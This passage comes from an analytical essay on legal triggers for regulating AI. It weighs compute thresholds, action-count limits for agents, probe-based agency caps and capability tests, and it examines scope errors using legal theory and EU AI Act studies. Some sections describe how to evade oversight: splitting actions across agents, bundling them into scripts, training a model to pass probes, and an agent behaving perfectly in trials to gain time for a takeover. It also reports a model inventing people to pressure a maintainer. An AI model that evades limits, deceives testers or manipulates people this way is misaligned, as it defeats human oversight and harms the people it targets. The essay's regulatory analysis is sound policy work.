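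Even the lower threshold would not have covered the drug design software that generated the structure of the nerve agent VX, because that software worked with small molecules instead of biological sequences and needed far fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

### Capable models that stay under the threshold

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best reasoning models in the world when it came out. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first large run therefore took

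6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

which is a third of the EU's upper threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. R1 was not necessarily dangerous, but a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have missed it. The Commission does have a remedy, because it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That would bring back the capability test that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

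Developers have several ways to get more ability from less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the savings:

- Training a new model with the help of an existing one, for example by having it imitate the older model's answers, can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. This kind of imitation is called distillation.
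- Enlarging a partly trained model instead of starting again saves 20% to 76%. At the top of that range, a developer could get for under 10<sup>25</sup> operations what would otherwise take 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.
- Letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute when it answers can usually make up for about 100 times less training.

The EU's guidelines make distillation easier to use as a loophole, because a developer that distils a model does not have to count the compute used to train the original. A developer distilling another company's model may not know that figure, which is a practical reason for the rule. But as a result, the developers of a large model and of a smaller one distilled from it can have very different duties even when the two models have similar skills.

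The third method works because a model can try many approaches to a problem, check them and keep the best. A company with millions of users would have to pay for the extra compute on every answer, which is expensive. The expense is much less of an obstacle for someone who wants one working attack on one network, and that person may be the one the law is meant to stop.

A law could also count run-time compute, but Osogami sees several problems with that. Researchers know less about how ability grows with run-time compute than with training compute. Many people can run the same agent on the same problem without knowing about each other, and each extra attempt raises the chance that one of them finds a harmful shortcut. It is also unclear where one run ends, because an agent can save its results and another agent can continue from them. And if an agent keeps learning from its own work, there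 is no clear line between running it and training it.

Supporters of compute thresholds can still point out that, as Arnold and Bernardo note, a model with more training tends to do better for any given amount of run-time compute. The largest models are also the most likely to have abilities that nobody expected. A developer who trains a model less to stay under the limit ends up with a worse model, so Heim and Koessler considered compute thresholds hard to evade. They accepted that better training methods would gradually weaken the link between compute and ability, but regarded this as ordinary progress that regulators could follow by adjusting the threshold.

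It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Regulators should lower the threshold if that model's abilities were dangerous, but raise it if three years of use had shown them to be harmless. A threshold that is never updated can cover large models that turned out to be safe while also missing small ones that turned out to be unsafe. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the EU's compute thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

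### A limit on how much an agent does alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes that regulators limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. Like Cohen's ban, this limit is aimed at what an agent could achieve through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

The limit would rise with experience. If regulators had good evidence that sequences of up to 999 actions carry very low risk, they would allow sequences of 1,000, and after enough experience with those, slightly longer ones. Osogami compares this to the reasoning behind compute thresholds, where a good record with models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations gives some confidence about models trained with 10<sup>25</sup>.

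Much of the earlier research on safe agents tried to judge whether an action was safe in the situation where the agent took it. That works in a simple simulated world, but nobody can list all the real-world situations that might lead to catastrophe, or observe the world well enough to tell when an agent is in one. Counting actions avoids this problem because the agent's software already records the agent's actions.

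A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent can take, a limit on how many it can take alone, and evidence that sequences of actions below that limit are safe. The count could include actions like sending an email, calling another program or moving a robot arm, and leave out steps with no outside effect, such as writing a word or updating a private plan. A regulator would set a different limit for each type of agent. An agent that reached its limit would shut down or continue under careful human supervision.

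The drug study would do fairly well under this rule. Suppose the limit is 1,000 outside actions, and the agent needs 300 for each three-week round of searches, orders and messages. Over eleven rounds it would take 3,300 actions and have to stop three times. A pharmacologist could review its work during the wait for test results. A programming agent that took 5,000 actions a day would have to stop about five times a day. That would be much more annoying, but it wouldn't be a ban. An agent that broke into a hospital's network in 400 actions would never reach the limit.

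Osogami's answer to the hospital case is that developers should remove harmful actions from the list. That is possible for an agent with a short list, but a programming agent usually has access to a command line, where a single action can run almost any program. If a developer can't check that each action is safe because the list is too open-ended, Osogami writes, "such an agent is not yet fit for deployment". Read strictly, that would rule out most programming agents that companies use today, without any need to count their actions.

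The command line also makes the limit easy to evade. An agent can write a script that sends 10,000 emails and then run it, which might count as one action. Regulators could count each email instead, but they would have to decide how finely to count every other kind of action.

Dividing the work among several agents is another way around the limit, so Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together. With a limit of 1,000 actions each, the more than 1,000 agents reported in OpenAI's July incident could have taken over a million actions in total. With a shared limit of 1,000, they would have reached it after about one action each. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

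The proposal rests on reasoning, not experiments. Its main argument is that a longer sequence lets an agent achieve more, including more harm, though Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk. Cohen's argument about tests suggests a more serious difficulty. If a takeover needs 30 days of work, a patient agent will behave perfectly in every 29-day trial. The regulator would then see an excellent safety record and raise the limit to 30 days, giving the agent enough time for the takeover.

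Even so, a limit would help against such an agent while the limit stayed low, particularly if reviewers understood the agent's work. An employee who clicked "approve" every 1,000 actions would provide very little protection. Osogami expects the rule to slow the growth of autonomy and considers that an advantage.

### A cap on an agent's agency

Counting actions shows how long an agent worked, but not how determined it was. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure the agency of the model itself, separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts:

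- Preference rigidity is how firmly a system sticks to the same preferences from one task to the next.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

Researchers would measure persistence inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple formula trained to estimate a property from those numbers. The researchers would collect examples of the model giving up and examples of it trying again, then train a probe to tell them apart.

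A second probe would let them change the property as well as read it. It supplies a direction, *v*, and the software adds some amount of it to the model's numbers, *h*, while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + α × *v*

The software adjusts α until the first probe shows the chosen level, from −1 (very low) to 1 (very high). Boddy and Joseph call this control a slider. It could let a company reduce a model's persistence without making the model less intelligent, which no compute threshold can do.

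With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and put an absolute ceiling on agency where an agent might endanger society. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low independence and rigidity but high persistence, for reliability. A research assistant might have more independence but low rigidity, so that it still follows its user's guidance.

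Boddy and Joseph's evidence is indirect. Other researchers had used probes to read and change a chatbot's beliefs about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph think the same method could work for agency, but they did not build the sliders, and they say the approach still needs testing. Persistence may well be harder to target than a belief about someone's age, because it appears over many steps and may not correspond to any single direction in the model's activations.

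Even a cap that worked could catch the wrong agents. The agents that designed DNA strands to bind to thrombin failed completely in their first round, then changed their approach and had much more success by the third, which fits Boddy and Joseph's definition of goal persistence almost exactly. Claude Mythos 5 was also persistent when it invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. A cap on persistence might have prevented both or neither, depending on how low it was set. Preference rigidity might separate the two cases better if the DNA-design agents would drop their goal when told to and Mythos 5 would not, but nobody has measured this.

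A cap would also miss simple tools that a person could use to design a toxin, because these tools have no persistence. Scientist AI could likewise pass even a very strict cap while still being good at science. Boddy and Joseph see their proposal as a way to reduce the same risks and keep some of the benefits of agents.

Persistence can also come from outside the model. If a model tends to stop early, a developer could write a short program that prompts it to try again each time it stops. The probes would show low persistence, but the whole system would never stop trying. Regulators would need to test the complete agent as well as the model inside it.

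Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to fool than tests of behaviour, because a deceptive model controls what it writes more easily than what happens inside it. This may be true of a model that nobody has trained to defeat the probes, but a developer who wanted to pass could train a model until the readings looked good, without knowing whether its behaviour had changed. Anyone who downloaded an open model could also remove the slider.

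A legal ceiling would work only if the number meant the same thing for every model. Boddy and Joseph would base the scale on how much the probe's readings vary across a standard set of tasks, and they expect the results to be comparable between models. But if one model's readings vary much more than another's, the same setting could correspond to quite different behaviour.

### Comparing the four triggers

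Arnold and Bernardo suggest judging a threshold by how closely it follows the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is to the people it covers, and how well it survives changes in technology. They think compute does well on clarity and resistance to evasion, while capability follows risk more closely and ages better. The two proposals for agents have different strengths:

| Trigger | Ease of checking | Helpful systems it could catch | Dangerous systems it could miss | Ease of evasion |
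|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Hard; needs a trained model and skilled testers | Security tools, AI agents that do safety research | Systems with an ability that nobody tested | Moderate; a developer can avoid testing and a model can hide an ability |
| Compute | Easy, even before training | Large general-purpose models with good safeguards | Small, specialised or distilled models, and those that rely on run-time compute | Moderate; the methods exist but some cost money or ability |
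| Autonomy | Easy for simple agents, hard for agents with a command line | Programming agents, and to a lesser degree the drug study | Quick attacks, and tools that a person operates | Easy, by bundling actions or dividing them among agents |
| Agency | Not yet possible | Research agents that keep trying after failure | Toxin design tools, and models that other software keeps restarting | Probably easy with open models, unknown for others |

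The best trigger depends on which danger the legislature wants to prevent. If it fears people using AI to make weapons or break into networks, a capability test is the closest fit, because the danger lies in the system's skill and depends little on how long it runs. If it fears agents escaping control, autonomy and agency are more relevant than compute. A large model that only answers questions would worry Cohen much less than a smaller one that pursued a goal for a year.

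Compute is the only one of the four criteria that regulators can check cheaply before a model exists, which is why it is already in the law while the other two alternatives to capability tests are still proposals. But it sorts models by size rather than by whether they are dangerous or helpful.

Osogami's limit does less harm than a ban when it catches a helpful agent by mistake, which the table doesn't show. The agent stops until someone reviews its work, which might delay the drug study by an afternoon, while a ban would end the whole project.

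## How should helpful systems wrongly caught be weighed against dangerous ones missed?

A broader rule usually misses fewer dangerous systems but covers more helpful ones. To choose between rules, a legislature needs to put the two kinds of mistake on a common scale. The simplest way is to estimate the expected loss under each rule:

expected loss = (harmless systems covered × cost of covering each) + (dangerous systems missed × harm each one does)

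The cost of covering a system includes what the public loses as well as what the developer spends. Suppose the university laboratory's drug study has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a treatment worth $1 billion to patients. Banning the study would then cost patients $50 million on average, even if the laboratory loses only a small grant. Harm is averaged in the same way, so a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage counts as $100 million.

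### An example with invented numbers

If 5 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a rule covers 4 of those and 95 harmless ones, the rule is fairly accurate, since it catches 80% of the dangerous systems and less than 10% of the harmless ones. But only about 4% of the systems it covers are dangerous, because harmless systems are so much more common.

If each dangerous system does harm *H* and covering each harmless system costs *c*, the loss is 5*H* without the rule and 95*c* + *H* with it. The rule therefore pays when

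4*H* > 95*c*

If the rule requires a report that costs $0.5 million per harmless system, the total cost is $47.5 million, and the rule is worth its cost if each dangerous system would have done at least about $12 million of harm. If the rule is a ban that costs $50 million per harmless system, the total rises to $4.75 billion and the harm needed to justify it rises to about $1.2 billion per dangerous system.

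This comparison overstates the case for the reporting duty, because it assumes that a report prevents harm as reliably as a ban. If reports prevented only a tenth of the harm, the duty's benefits would exceed its costs only if each dangerous system would otherwise cause more than about $119 million in harm. That threshold is still a tenth of the one for a fully effective ban.

Now suppose the legislature tightens the threshold so that the rule covers 3 of the dangerous systems and only 20 harmless ones.

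| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems covered | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Harmless systems covered | 95 of 995 | 20 of 995 |
| Share of covered systems that are dangerous | 4% | 13% |
| Harm per dangerous system at which reporting beats no rule | $12 million | $3.3 million |
| Harm per dangerous system at which a ban beats no rule | $1.2 billion | $333 million |

The broad ban is the best choice only if each dangerous system would do more than $3.75 billion of harm. It catches one more dangerous system than the narrow ban, but also 75 more harmless ones, which costs another $3.75 billion. If the harm is between $1.2 billion and $3.75 billion, the broad ban is better than no ban, but the narrow ban is better still. If the rule required reporting instead of a ban, the threshold would be $37.5 million.

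The example also assumes that someone knows which systems are dangerous, and supporters of bans deny that anyone does. Their objection is easy to include by giving each system a probability *p* of being dangerous. Covering it then pays when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If a dangerous system would do $10 billion of harm, a ban costing $50 million is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.5%, and a report costing $0.5 million is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.005%. A supporter of the ban needs some reason to think the chance that the drug-study agent is dangerous is 1 in 200 and not 1 in 20,000, but doesn't have to show that it is probably dangerous.

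### Why better wording cannot remove both errors

Careful drafting can reduce both errors, but Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explained why any rule will misfit its purpose somewhere. A rule is a generalisation that officials follow even when it doesn't serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some irresponsible forty-year-olds to drive. If the police could ignore the age limit whenever a driver seemed responsible, it would be only a rule of thumb. DeCew, a philosopher who reviewed Schauer's book on the subject, noted that he doesn't consider rules that misfit in this way defective. When a bad case comes up, people have to decide whether to keep the rule or revise it.

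Capability rules belong to an old type of law that forbids something fairly innocent because it often accompanies something harmful. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) describes one such law, under which failing to report the birth of a child who later went missing counted as infanticide. An unmarried mother might have sent the child to live with distant relatives, but innocent explanations like this were unlikely. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought such offences were necessary evils when law enforcement was imperfect.

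The inference is much weaker in the invented example, where 96% of the covered systems are harmless, so it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. Supporters could better defend the rule as a precaution, like a quarantine that confines many people who turn out to be healthy. But a quarantine normally ends after a few weeks, and people aren't sent to prison for having been exposed.

#### Three ways to word the same rule

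Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), used the retirement of airline pilots to show what drafters have to trade away. Pilots should stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause is greater than the cost of replacing them. Diver compared three ways to put this into law, and each has a rough equivalent for AI agents:

| Rule for pilots | Rule for agents | Advantage | Disadvantage |
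|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | No agent may pursue a goal for more than 30 days | Everyone understands it | It stops safe pilots and agents and misses some unsafe ones |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk | No agent may pose an unreasonable risk | It is short and close to the purpose | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
| Tables combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on | Tables combine test scores, training method, tools and so on | It may sort cases accurately | It is hard to apply |

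Diver wanted a rule to be transparent (its words have a settled meaning), accessible (people can apply it without too much effort) and congruent (it produces the results its makers wanted). Improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, an exception for fit pilots over 60 requires a definition of fitness, and a definition such as "reasonably healthy" is vague. Officials who process requests for exceptions may also have to do much of the work the simple rule was meant to save.

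The best balance depends on the rule. Diver expected sensible lawmakers to prefer flexible or intricate rules when putting a case in the wrong category does serious harm. He thought transparency mattered more when a law forbids harmful conduct, and courts help by reading criminal statutes strictly. The Sanders–Casar bill needs transparency as well as flexibility or intricacy, because errors in either direction could do serious harm and violators could face prison.

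Licensing eases this conflict. Diver observed that lawmakers tend to word licensing standards more loosely than prohibitions, because a licence depends on a prediction about future conduct and the standard mainly guides the officials who make that prediction. Judging whether an agent will stay under control also requires a prediction, which is an argument for licensing advanced agents rather than banning them. Cohen would reply that officials can't make this prediction by testing the agent.

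#### What economists of law add

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analysed the costs and benefits of making laws precise. As Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, summarises their argument, even a perfect rule covers too much and too little, and these errors cause greater losses when the conduct it regulates varies more. A vague standard avoids some of these errors but introduces others, because courts also make mistakes. AI systems vary enormously in what they do and how people use them, so a single cut-off is likely to cause greater losses for AI than for something more uniform.

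Ehrlich and Posner also thought an overinclusive rule might do little damage if the only penalty was compensation for actual harm. A laboratory whose agent hurt nobody would owe little or nothing, so it could break the rule and finish its study. Johnston agreed about badly wrong rules, but thought people would still obey a slightly wrong one because obeying protects them from liability.

The 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would remove this option for helpful systems. But compensation alone would do little to deter the worst accidents, because no developer could pay for the deaths of millions of people. A penalty severe enough to deter developers from risking a catastrophe will usually also deter those whose systems are harmless.

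A legislature could instead leave the details until later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when their content is set. A rule, such as a list of chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, has its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on releasing "hazardous substances", gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or agency decides whether a particular chemical was hazardous.

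Rules can be more finely tuned than standards, although people often assume the reverse. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked to set a fair tax. A detailed rule is most worthwhile when the harm varies widely from case to case and information is cheap. For AI, the harm varies but the information is expensive, so cheaper and more reliable tests would make a finer rule worth having. Kaplow adds that precision is worth more in licensing than in rules that penalise past conduct, because a licensing decision directly controls what happens next.

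A standard, like a rule based on harm, may act too late when the first disaster could be one we don't recover from. This is a good reason to settle some of the law's content in advance, even if that makes the law cruder.

Legislators who expect to get a law's scope wrong may have reason to draft it broadly, since officials may find it easier to correct a rule that is too wide than one that is too narrow. Schauer considers a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a smaller use of power than extending the rule to keep out bears and pigs. Likewise, an official can exempt a harmless agent from a ban as an act of leniency, but punishing the owner of an agent that the ban doesn't mention would mean inventing a crime.

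Schauer warned that the answer depends on whether one thinks it worse for officials to use power wrongly or to fail to use it. Drafting broadly to play safe also leaves developers dependent on officials' goodwill. *Rule Porousness and Design*, a 2008 Harvard Law Review note, compares the costs of a carefully tailored rule with those of a broad one that officials enforce loosely. The broad rule takes less work to draft, but loose enforcement wouldn't help the drug study much, because a university would be unlikely to let its staff risk prison in the hope that prosecutors would leave them alone.

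### The argument from extinction

If a missed system could cause human extinction, the harm in the formula becomes enormous. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The broad ban in the example costs $4.75 billion, so it would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 in 100 million. A ban that cost a thousand times as much would need to lower the chance by 6 in 100,000.

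Many supporters of a ban put the risk of extinction from AI at several per cent or more. If they are right, a ban that removed even a hundredth of that risk would be easily justified, almost regardless of how many helpful systems it caught. This calculation leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. Anyone who counts their lives as a loss has a far stronger reason to avoid extinction.

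The two errors also differ in whether people can undo them. A laboratory can build a wrongly banned agent ten years later, once researchers know how to make it safe. Patients who died in the meantime would not have benefited, but later patients would. If a missed dangerous agent caused extinction, there would be no later patients. Most of medicine and industry would also keep improving without advanced agents, as they did before, so a ban would slow progress but not end it.

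A supporter can add that a broad scope would be only a nuisance if a good regulator licensed obviously safe systems within a week. It would then make sense to cover hundreds of harmless systems to catch one more dangerous one. But if each decision took three years, the licence requirement would be close to a ban.

### The argument from lost benefits

Delays can also kill people. Suppose a ban postpones by five years a treatment that would have prevented 10,000 deaths a year. The ban then causes 50,000 deaths, about the number expected from a 6 in a million chance of extinction, counting only people alive today. If the ban postponed a hundred such treatments, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 6 in 10,000 to save more people than it killed. The ban may still be justified, but supporters would have to show that it lowers the risk by that much.

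Some of the banned systems might prevent disasters. The agents that corrected misbehaviour in small models could help make larger ones safe, and tools like Atlantis find flaws before attackers do. These systems become more valuable as the possible disasters get worse. In the example, the narrow ban misses two dangerous systems and the broad ban misses one. If the safety tools that only the narrow ban spares would stop more than one of those two, the narrow ban leads to fewer disasters and is the better choice, even if each disaster meant extinction.

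A supporter of the broad ban may doubt that the tools are so effective, especially against a system that can deceive its testers. That is a good reason to expect less from the tools, but it is about how well they work. Pointing out how terrible extinction would be doesn't answer the objection.

#### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Critics also worry that the formula can justify almost anything if the possible harm is large enough. In the example, a legislature could ban the remaining 900 harmless systems for another $45 billion. If extinction is counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the benefit of this ban would exceed its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 6 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate risks precisely enough to rule out a reduction that small, so the same argument would support banning systems as harmless as a chatbot that looks up train times.

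Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the stranger names a large enough reward, a strict calculation of expected value favours handing over the wallet. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about why.

Tiny probabilities can also support either side. A ban might slightly raise the risk of extinction by moving research to a less careful country, or by blocking a system that would have helped stop a pandemic. If supporters can justify a ban by citing a one in a million chance that it saves humanity, opponents can cite an equal chance that it causes extinction. The formula's result then depends on which possibilities people have thought to include.

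Supporters reasonably reply that they don't think the risk is tiny. If the risk of extinction from AI is around 5%, taking it seriously doesn't require an unusual attitude to small probabilities. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that.

But most of a 5% risk from AI as a whole might come from a few very capable agents, which even a narrow rule would catch. The additional systems that a broad rule covers might pose only a tiny risk, so its supporters need to show that those systems add enough to the total to justify covering them. The large overall risk is a much better argument for having some rule than for choosing the broadest one.

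#### Rules that fail to pass or don't last

A rule must also become law to prevent harm, and a narrow bill like the one Casar discussed in November may attract more votes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the broad rule in the example has a 10% chance of passing and the narrow rule 20%. On average, the broad rule would then catch 0.4 dangerous systems and the narrow rule 0.6.

This objection to broad rules holds however high the stakes are. If extinction is so bad that the burden on harmless systems doesn't matter, a legislature should prefer the rule that is likely to catch a larger number of dangerous systems. In the example, that is the narrow rule whenever its chance of passing is more than a third higher. Campaigners for a broad rule may reply that even a failed bill could help a narrower one to pass, by making it seem moderate in comparison. But the broad bill might instead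 persuade moderate legislators that every bill on the subject is extreme, and it is hard to tell in advance which will happen.

Overbroad rules may also weaken once they are in force. Johnston argued that people tend to fight the cases where a clear rule fits badly, so judges who learn about the rule mainly from those cases will think it more unfair than it is. They then add exceptions and may eventually abandon it. Johnston was writing about accident law, but a ban on AI could weaken in a similar way. Newspapers could interview a scientist who had to stop a promising drug study, but they couldn't identify the people the ban had saved from a disaster.

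### Where the disagreement is about facts and where it is about values

Much of the disagreement is about facts, even when it sounds moral. People who agree that extinction would be the worst outcome can still disagree about how many systems could cause it, how many of those a rule would catch, and whether developers abroad would stop too. They can also disagree about how fast a regulator would approve safe systems and whether the helpful work could continue by other means. Some of the factual questions are very hard to answer, particularly how likely a future system is to escape control, but they are still factual because evidence could change people's minds.

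How much future generations should count is a question of values. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and who has a parent with an incurable disease, might reasonably accept more risk for faster medical progress than someone who gives equal weight to people born in a thousand years. The balance also depends on how far one trusts officials with power. American law already treats some errors as worse than others for similar reasons. Diver attributed the Supreme Court's objections to rigid death penalty laws to its view that executing someone by mistake is a very serious error.

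Deciding what to call harmless involves both facts and value judgments. Even if we knew that the drug-study agent had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming dangerous, we would still have to judge whether that chance is low enough to leave it alone.

People can also agree on every number and still choose differently. Suppose a ban would certainly cause 50,000 deaths by delaying treatments, and having no ban would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. That chance amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, counting only people alive today, so the ban is better by the formula. Some people would refuse to let 50,000 patients die to prevent something that almost certainly wouldn't happen. Others would support the ban even if it caused 100,000 deaths, because they think losing all of humanity is worse than losing the same number of lives one at a time.

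## Can overbroad scope be predicted before a rule takes effect?

Before a legislature passes a rule, it can estimate how many existing systems the rule would cover, how often careful readers would disagree about whether it covers a system, and roughly what compliance would cost. It can't yet estimate with any confidence how many of the covered systems are harmless, although the formula for expected loss depends on that number. This is partly because few people have tried and partly because people disagree about which systems are dangerous.

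### How to test a draft rule

A legislature could try its draft out on real systems. Suppose the draft is the ban on any agent able to pursue a goal for more than 30 days. A full test would go like this:

1. Officials list, say, 200 existing AI systems, with enough detail about each for someone to apply the rule. The list should resemble the whole market, including products that companies don't advertise.
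2. Three people, some of them lawyers and some engineers, apply the draft to every system without consulting each other. They answer "covered", "not covered" or "unsure".
3. Officials measure how often the readers agree and compare the result with how often they would have agreed by chance.
4. A separate group judges how dangerous each system is. Nobody tells this group what the readers decided, because people may call a system dangerous simply because a rule covers it.
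5. Officials compare the two sets of answers, counting the harmless systems that the draft covers and the dangerous ones that it misses.
6. Everyone repeats the exercise with descriptions of systems likely to exist in a few years.

If all three readers say the ban covers 30 of the 200 systems and spares 140, but they can't agree about the other 30, then the ban covers between 15% and 30% of the list. If the second group judges 3 of the 30 clearly covered systems dangerous and 17 harmless, but can't decide about the remaining 10, then the ban wrongly catches between 57% and 90% of those 30. Even with a range that wide, the legislature can see that most of the clear cases are errors and that better wording might settle the 30 disputed ones.

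Repeating the test for future systems matters most when an ability is improving fast. A rule that covered models with a time horizon above 170 hours would have applied to no public model in November 2026. At the rate of doubling that METR measured, it would apply to the best public models by about September 2027, perhaps before the rule took effect. Officials can learn about some future systems by asking organisations about their plans. The EU's data protection supervisor included systems not yet in use when it mapped AI systems that might count as high-risk under the AI Act (EDPS, 2025).

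The choice of readers can also bias the result. A company that opposes a bill gains by showing that the bill would ban popular products, but once the bill becomes law, the company gains by arguing that the law doesn't cover its own products. Independent readers avoid this problem. Including people who will apply the rule at work also helps, like the practitioners in *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), who classified systems under the AI Act with a web-based tool.

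### What the EU expected and what people later counted

The closest attempts to predict overbroad scope concern the AI Act's high-risk category. That category depends mainly on how a system is used, for example in hiring or as a safety component of a machine, so these attempts tested a rule based on use rather than capability.

The most commonly quoted figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The Commission based this estimate on the category being meant for exceptional circumstances, not on a count, and noted that legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. Its drafters had screened 132 use cases against risk criteria, but they did so to decide what to put on the list, not to measure how much of the market it would cover. A supporting study assumed that high-risk systems made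 up 10% of AI investment and acknowledged that the actual proportion was unknown, in a passage quoted by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament.

The Commission used this guess to estimate the law's cost. It calculated that compliance would cost at most about €3 billion in 2025 if the law covered every AI application in the EU. It then took 5% to 15% of that and arrived at €100 million to €500 million. If the true share were 30%, the same calculation would give €900 million.

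#### Three readers and 535 systems

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues came closest to the full test in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). They started with 760 entries from a German database in which companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. They removed 225, mostly because the description lacked detail or named a technology but no use for it. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then applied the Commission's 2021 draft to the remaining 535. They worked separately on 50 entries at a time and met after each batch to discuss their differences.

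They did not reach a classification for 21 entries. Of the other 514, they classed 160 (31%) as high-risk, 39 (8%) as subject only to transparency duties and 315 (61%) as low-risk. They found no prohibited systems, which is unsurprising because people join the database voluntarily.

All three had given the same answer before any discussion for 311 of the 514 entries, or 60.5%. If they had answered at random, in the proportions of the final classification, they would all have agreed on about

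0.311<sup>3</sup> + 0.076<sup>3</sup> + 0.613<sup>3</sup> ≈ 26%

Hauer and colleagues consider 60.5% very high, given that nobody wrote the descriptions with the law in mind. It is still less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

(60.5 − 26) / (100 − 26) ≈ 47%

The readers didn't agree significantly more often as they gained experience, and they were unsure roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. At least one reader was unsure about each of 139 entries, but all three were unsure about only 3. The legal scholar tended to have trouble with specialised technology and the computer scientists with references to other laws, so either profession working alone would have left many more gaps.

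Some of the 21 entries were unsettled because the draft covered AI used as a "safety component", and the readers couldn't decide whether that phrase included the noise reduction in a hearing aid or a map of sea ice for ships. Three other entries were systems that predict when a machine needs maintenance. Such a system is probably not a safety component while engineers still do their usual checks. But if engineers come to trust the predictions and stop checking, a failure could become dangerous, and the law might then cover a product that hasn't changed. A test done before the law took effect would miss this unless someone considered how people would behave later.

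#### Business systems and start-ups

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 systems from ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It judged 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and 1 possibly prohibited, and it couldn't classify the other 42. For instance, the draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but it was unclear whether recommending a task counts as allocating it.

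The high-risk share in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI understood from European institutions that most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower-risk class, but it expected companies to treat them as high-risk to be safe. If companies do this, vague wording widens a rule's scope in practice, even when courts would later read the rule narrowly.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by the appliedAI Institute, a related non-profit, is the largest count since the AI Act became law and covers 628 German start-ups. The Institute used a language model to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites. It then used the outputs of five other models as votes on the legal class of each use, and two people reviewed the results. The Institute couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency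 duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

The appliedAI Institute concluded that the Commission's 5% to 15% doesn't apply to German start-ups. But the Commission was estimating the share of applications, while the Institute counted companies and put each one in the class of its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of companies with at least one would be

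1 − 0.93<sup>4</sup> ≈ 25%

Given this result, the share of applications could be well within the Commission's range. It is probably higher than 7%, because a company that makes one medical product often makes several, but the published figure for companies isn't enough to determine it.

The same project also shows the risk of leaving a scope test to language models. Compared with the final human decisions, the models wrongly flagged 49 low-risk start-ups as high-risk and missed none of the 142 high-risk ones. Without human review, the estimated high-risk share would have been 35%. The finding that the models missed none is somewhat doubtful, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own and may have been reluctant to overrule them.

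The table puts all three counts on the same basis by including the cases that nobody could classify.

| Count | What it classified | High-risk share if every unclear case is lower-risk | High-risk share if every unclear case is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | 106 business systems | 18% | 58% |
| Hauer and colleagues | 535 project descriptions | 30% | 34% |
| appliedAI Institute | 628 start-ups | 23% | 34% |

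Hauer and colleagues' range looks narrow partly because they had already removed so many entries with poor descriptions. Their high-risk share also depends heavily on medical devices, which made up 98 of their 160 high-risk systems. Without those, the share would have been 62 of 416, or 15%. A random sample of 514 systems would have had a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so a representative list matters much more here than a longer one.

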